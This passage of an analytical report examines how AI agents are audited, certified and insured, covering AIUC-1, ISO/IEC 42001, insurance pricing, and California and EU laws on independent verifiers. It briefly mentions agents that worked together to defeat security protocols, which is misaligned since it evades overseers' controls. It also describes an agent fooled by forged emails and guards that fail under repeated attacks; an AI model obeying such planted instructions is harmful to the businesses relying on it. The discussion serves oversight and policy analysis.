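Reputation is a limited safeguard because it encourages honesty only when the people who choose the auditor want honest results. Andersen surrendered its American accounting licences in 2002 after a criminal conviction over Enron. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but the damage to the firm's reputation kept it from returning as a viable business, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*. The risk of such a loss hadn't made Andersen drop Enron. In Gujarat, auditors had an incentive to build a reputation for leniency because it brought them clients.

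An evaluator with several clients depends less on any one of them. Andersen had many clients, however, and still gave in when Enron complained about Bass. The partners who manage one large account may depend on it even if the firm doesn't. The clients may also all prefer mild tests. Competition between them helps when an evaluator runs the same test on everyone's models, because each developer has a reason to complain if a rival gets an easier version. This makes Gray Swan's rankings somewhat more trustworthy than a private report on a single model.

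How much the conflict matters also depends on who will use the result. A manufacturer that hires a firm to attack its purchasing agent before launch wants to hear about every weakness so that it can repair the agent. But when its bank asks for proof that the agent is safe, the manufacturer would rather the firm report few weaknesses. The firm would have much less reason to be lenient if the bank chose it and the manufacturer only paid the bill.

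## Do certification, insurance and law improve the incentives?

A bank that wants proof that the manufacturer's purchasing agent is safe will probably ask whether the manufacturer has a certificate for the agent or insurance against its mistakes, rather than hire its own testers. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), offers both. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic (Fortune, 2025).

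### How a company earns an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC's standard for agents, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements, according to ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate. They fall under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* gives examples, such as logging the agent's actions, telling people they are dealing with an AI, and guarding against the agent's use in cyberattacks. Some requirements are optional, and the controls a company needs depend on what its agent can do.

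The company first chooses which agent to certify. Schellman, the first auditing firm AIUC accredited, says AIUC's staff then review the company's policies, documents and safeguards for gaps. Next, an accredited auditor collects evidence and writes a report. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. AIUC itself attacks the agent, using more than 5,000 scenarios based on real events, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. If the agent passes, AIUC issues the certificate. Schellman says the whole process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations, while CompliancePoint says it takes five to ten for those that already govern their AI well.

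The company needs a new audit every year to keep the certificate, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer who relies on it might not know that the agent has done badly in a later test. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* therefore advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly result.

Besides ElevenLabs, the certified companies include Intercom, which sells the customer service agent Fin, and the coding company Cursor, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*. Each may display the certificate and badge, but it can properly claim only that a particular agent met the standard at the time of the audit. Zeltser, a security executive, points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor therefore decides what counts as part of the agent and which tools and data flows the audit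 includes.

Suppose the manufacturer bought its purchasing agent from a certified vendor. The vendor's audit may have covered an agent that reads invoices and suggests payments. If the manufacturer then connected the agent to the company's account and rewrote its instructions, the certificate would provide little information about the modified agent.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. An auditor visiting the manufacturer would ask who is responsible for the purchasing agent, whether anyone has assessed its risks, and what happens after a wrong payment. If the manufacturer had followed a sound procedure for dealing with the risk of forged emails, it could pass even if its agent would obey one.

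| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | One agent | An organisation's management of AI |
| Main evidence | Attacks on the agent, plus code, logs and documents | Documents, records and procedures |
| Who approves the auditors | AIUC | Accreditation bodies |
| Follow-up | Quarterly tests and a yearly audit | Surveillance audits |

For a bank worried about forged emails, AIUC-1 is the more relevant of the two. But a test of the agent goes out of date when the agent changes, and a good management system should prompt the manufacturer to test again. Zeltser recommends asking vendors for both.

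ISO/IEC 42001 has better oversight of its auditors than AIUC-1 does. Three outside bodies accredit the British certifier BSI for ISO/IEC 42001, and they can withdraw accreditation if its work is poor. BSI also audits companies' controls for AIUC-1, but AIUC itself oversees that work. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, quoted in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, argues that a paid auditor will always look somewhat partial and so needs an accreditor above it to enforce the rules. AIUC fills that role for its auditors but has no outside accreditor of its own.

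AIUC wrote the standard, helps companies find where they fall short of it, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that goes with them. According to a consultancy's listing on AWS (2026), an auditor is not allowed to help a client prepare for an audit that it will carry out. AIUC apparently doesn't apply this rule to itself.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business keeps them honest, because claims on certified agents would cost them money. PowerToFly goes further, saying the auditor has "real skin in the game". That seems wrong for firms such as Schellman, which audit the controls but don't appear to share in the insurance. It is only partly right for AIUC, which, according to Mindgard, earns commission on a partner insurer's business and doesn't carry the full risk. A run of bad claims would reduce AIUC's income and might end the partnership, so AIUC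 has a reason to test properly, though a weaker one than an insurer that had to pay the claims from its own capital.

### How a premium could reward safety

An insurer starts from the expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its cost. Suppose the purchasing agent has a 10 per cent chance each year of making one wrong payment of 40,000 euros. The expected loss is

0.10 × 40,000 = 4,000 euros a year.

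If the insurer adds half as much again for expenses, uncertainty and profit, the premium is 6,000 euros. The manufacturer can reduce it by making a loss less likely or less costly:

| Precaution | Yearly chance | Cost of a loss | Expected loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | €40,000 | €4,000 | €6,000 |
| Better-tested agent | 5% | €40,000 | €2,000 | €3,000 |
| Limit of €5,000 per payment | 10% | €5,000 | €500 | €750 |
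| Both | 5% | €5,000 | €250 | €375 |

The payment limit saves 5,250 euros a year, assuming an attacker can't get around it by sending more invoices. Better testing saves 3,000 euros on its own, but only 375 once the limit is in place. An insurer that priced the risk correctly would therefore encourage the manufacturer to adopt the limit first, whereas a seller of guardrails has little reason to do so.

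The savings are also small. No manufacturer would put an agent through weeks of certification to save 375 euros a year. For a vendor whose agent serves thousands of businesses, the savings could be large enough to matter, and the certificate may bring in more through sales than it saves in premiums.

All this depends on the insurer knowing the probabilities, and it has few claims to learn from. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a 10 per cent risk and a 5 per cent risk with the usual statistical test, it would need about 435 policies of each kind for a year. If the risks were 1 and 0.5 per cent, it would need about 4,700 of each. By the time it had collected the data, many customers would have moved to a new model. The insurer must therefore rely on test results and judgment, and the quality of the tests limits how accurately the discount can reflect the risk.

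Many customers may also suffer losses at the same time. Suppose the insurer sells 1,000 policies like the manufacturer's and collects 6 million euros a year. If the losses are independent, about 100 customers claim each year, and the total usually falls between 3.3 and 4.7 million. But if all the agents run on the same model, and once in ten years, on average, somebody finds an attack that works on all of them, the insurer pays nothing in most years and 40 million in a year with an attack. Claims still average 4 million a year, but a single attack uses up more than six years' premiums. The insurer would also have a 59 per cent chance of paying no claims in its first five years, and it might then cut premiums because it believed all its customers were careful.

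### What the 2026 policies cover

In February 2026 AIUC announced a policy for ElevenLabs, which it described as the world's first for an AI agent. The policy covers financial losses caused by data leaks and by hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Traditional insurers back the policy. By July, companies with an AIUC-1 certificate could buy up to $50 million of cover for risks that also included intellectual property infringement, according to SafeBase (2026). A typical customer may buy much less.

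These categories fit the manufacturer's problems only loosely. Paying the same invoice twice might count as a hallucination, depending on the wording. Paying on a forged email is harder to classify, because the agent accurately read a false message and didn't make anything up or leak anything. If the policy leaves out such payments, the insurer has no reason to offer a discount for an agent that resists them, and the manufacturer could insure its agent and still have its largest risk uncovered. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how insurers elsewhere have been pulling back from AI altogether.

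A limit on an insurance policy's payout weakens the incentive most for the worst accidents. Suppose an agent has one chance in 1,000 each year of doing $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $10 million a year, but an insurer that covers at most $50 million expects to pay only $50,000 a year. The premium would reflect half a per cent of the expected harm. Insurance is therefore better suited to payments an agent makes in error than to the catastrophes that frontier developers test for.

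### What public rules require

California has partly regulated the people who assess AI, but has done much less to make anyone hire them. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry couldn't be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law requires a company to have an audit, despite that article's headline.

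SB 813 provides for approved assessors called independent verification organisations. A state agency will designate them after considering their expertise, independence and methods. The chaptered text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets them charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. It expressly does not require anyone to hire one in order to develop, deploy or operate AI.

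AB 1405 applies to anyone who audits the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, these auditors must be on a public register. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, they may not evaluate their own earlier work or staff an audit with anyone who was responsible for its subject at the client in the past 12 months. They must also keep their reports for at least ten years. The digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

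A private AIUC-1 audit would probably fall outside AB 1405 because no state law requires it, so an unregistered firm could apparently keep doing these audits in 2029.

In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring outside assessment. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early enough and still found nobody suitable. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's underlying duties.

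| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Approved verifiers | Auditors of compliance with state law | Developers that sign |
| Who may assess | Organisations the state designates | Registered auditors | Qualified independent evaluators |
| What becomes public | The criteria for approval | The auditor's details | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where necessary |
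| Dates | In force 1 January 2027, criteria due 1 May 2027 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | AI Act duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

Californians will learn more about the assessors than about the AI systems they assess. Verifiers must send the state agency and the legislature an annual report on their methods and any changes in their funding or governance, but the report doesn't have to include their findings about any AI system. Under AB 1405, the audit report goes to the audited company, so a bank would still have to ask the manufacturer for it.

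The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is weaker than either approach. It is voluntary, so a company could break its commitment by dropping its independent auditor without breaking the law. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) contrasts this preference for self-regulation with California's growing list of laws.

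California may yet go further. On 18 September Newsom signed an order that brought forward the work on both laws. Its preamble, in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), refers to agents that had worked together to defeat security protocols. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verifiers. It must complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). (Mondaq gives both of these dates for the register in different places.)

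Under the order, a group of experts also advised on whether the state should compel frontier developers to accept outside checks. Their recommendations, published on 18 November, are proposals and are not binding as of December 2026. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would also be able to order a company to shut down a model in an emergency.

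Other governments are trying versions of the same idea. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a spring 2026 Connecticut law that sets up a pilot with up to five approved verifiers. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers.

### Which rules reach the manufacturer

Very few of these rules would affect the purchasing agent. The EU Code, the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act concern the companies that build models. So does SB 53, California's 2025 law that makes large frontier developers publish how they manage safety. SB 813 defines AI broadly enough to include the purchasing agent, so the manufacturer could hire an approved verifier, but it doesn't have to. The November recommendations call for standards that "all AI companies" must follow, a phrase that may not cover a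 manufacturer that only uses AI.

California's rules for deployers depend on what the AI does. SB 947 stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits from companies that operate companion chatbots. The EU's AI Act also sets deployers' duties according to the risk of the use, according to a comparison by the vendor Fini. Paying suppliers would probably rank low. A manufacturer that used an agent to fire people would therefore face more regulation than one that used an agent to pay suppliers. This is reasonable, because the manufacturer bears most of the cost of a wrong payment and already has good reason to prevent it.

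Most of the pressure to audit the purchasing agent will therefore come from banks, insurers and customers. Because so little law covers ordinary deployers, certificates matter more for them than for frontier developers.

### Do certificates become box-ticking?

Zeltser has seen this happen with SOC 2, a widely used report on a company's general security controls. Auditors competed for repeat business by promising fast, easy audits, which damaged the report's credibility. One cause was that companies chose their own auditors, as vendors also do under AIUC-1. Documents alone can satisfy some requirements in AIUC-1's safety and society sections.

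AIUC's certification is a real improvement on a review of documents, because the agent also has to withstand test attacks, and quarterly updates make it harder for vendors to prepare for a fixed list. But an agent that passed all 5,000 scenarios would have shown only that it resists attacks like those. Perplexity's guard stopped nearly all of the original attacks in its test but failed in most tasks when attackers could keep trying.

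A comparison of losses would be better evidence. If certified agents led to half as many claims as similar uncertified agents, it would be hard to argue that certification is just box-ticking. AIUC and its partner insurers are in the best position to make this comparison, but they would need to account for careful companies being more likely to seek certification.

### Are there enough competent auditors?

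In February 2026 only one organisation could audit for AIUC-1, according to the AWS listing. BSI and Sensiba have joined since, so a private standard can attract auditors fairly quickly. It is harder to tell whether they are good at the work. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients can't tell which auditors are legitimate, and that agents are the hardest systems to test. An outside auditor can often only red-team an agent or test its components one at a time, and then judge that the whole is probably safe.

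Business groups used this shortage to argue against the California laws. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was premature because auditing had no objective standards, and that a register without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The software industry group BSA made a similar complaint about SB 813, yet it welcomed August amendments that removed the state's power to develop such standards. Both groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits, but Bennett has a point about the register, because an auditor can join by supplying information about its services, certifications and procedures, without showing that it can find a fault.

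Supporters answer that expertise develops once there is demand for it. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, notes that American financial auditing acquired much of its system of shared standards and oversight after the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. California's timetable also allows some time for expertise to develop, with more than two years between the signing of AB 1405 and compulsory registration.

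The objection is much stronger against a mandate for all deployers than against one for frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues put the number of specialists in frontier AI assessment at a few hundred. If 300 of them worked in teams of six for four months at a time, like Apollo's team at OpenAI, they could complete 150 engagements a year, which is plenty for a handful of frontier developers. If they worked in pairs on ordinary agents and spent six weeks on each, they could complete about 1,300 a year, far too few for every company that uses agents. A mandate for frontier developers therefore looks feasible now, at least in terms of staffing, while one for all deployers would mostly produce hurried audits by newcomers.

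The EU Code excuses developers from hiring an evaluator if they can't find a qualified one. This avoids forcing them to hire a bad one, but a developer that doesn't want an evaluator may not search very hard.

### Could an approved verifier shield a company from lawsuits?

An early version of SB 813 would have made this objection very strong. If a model certified by an approved body injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, as the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The injured person could have won only by proving otherwise. Since developers could choose and pay their certifiers, they would have had reason to prefer a lenient certificate, which would have been easier to get than a strict one and given the same protection.

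The legislature removed the presumption. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but an audit may count in a company's favour. It could also count against the company. If an auditor had warned the manufacturer that its agent trusted changes of bank details in emails, and the manufacturer had done nothing, a supplier who lost money as a result would want to show the court the report. SB 813 doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so no court has yet had to decide the question.

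Connecticut's pilot gives certified companies some help in court, though not complete protection. Some help is defensible because few companies would voluntarily pay for an audit that could only be used against them. How much help they should get depends on how strict the verifiers are. A company that has passed a demanding test probably took more care than most, and a court can fairly take that into account, but the court learns almost nothing from a certificate that nearly every company gets.

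The Institute for Law & AI would avoid the problem by requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance. Victims could still sue, and insurers would risk their own capital when they assessed a developer. Compulsory insurance can be very powerful. CSIS recounts that most large oil terminals turn away uninsured tankers, so when Iranian cargoes became uninsurable, ships stopped carrying them and Iran's oil exports collapsed. But a developer would also have to stop work if no insurer would cover it, and many insurers are already reluctant to cover AI. A legislature could try to avoid this by requiring only a modest amount of cover, but the insurer would then have little reason to worry about damage above that amount.
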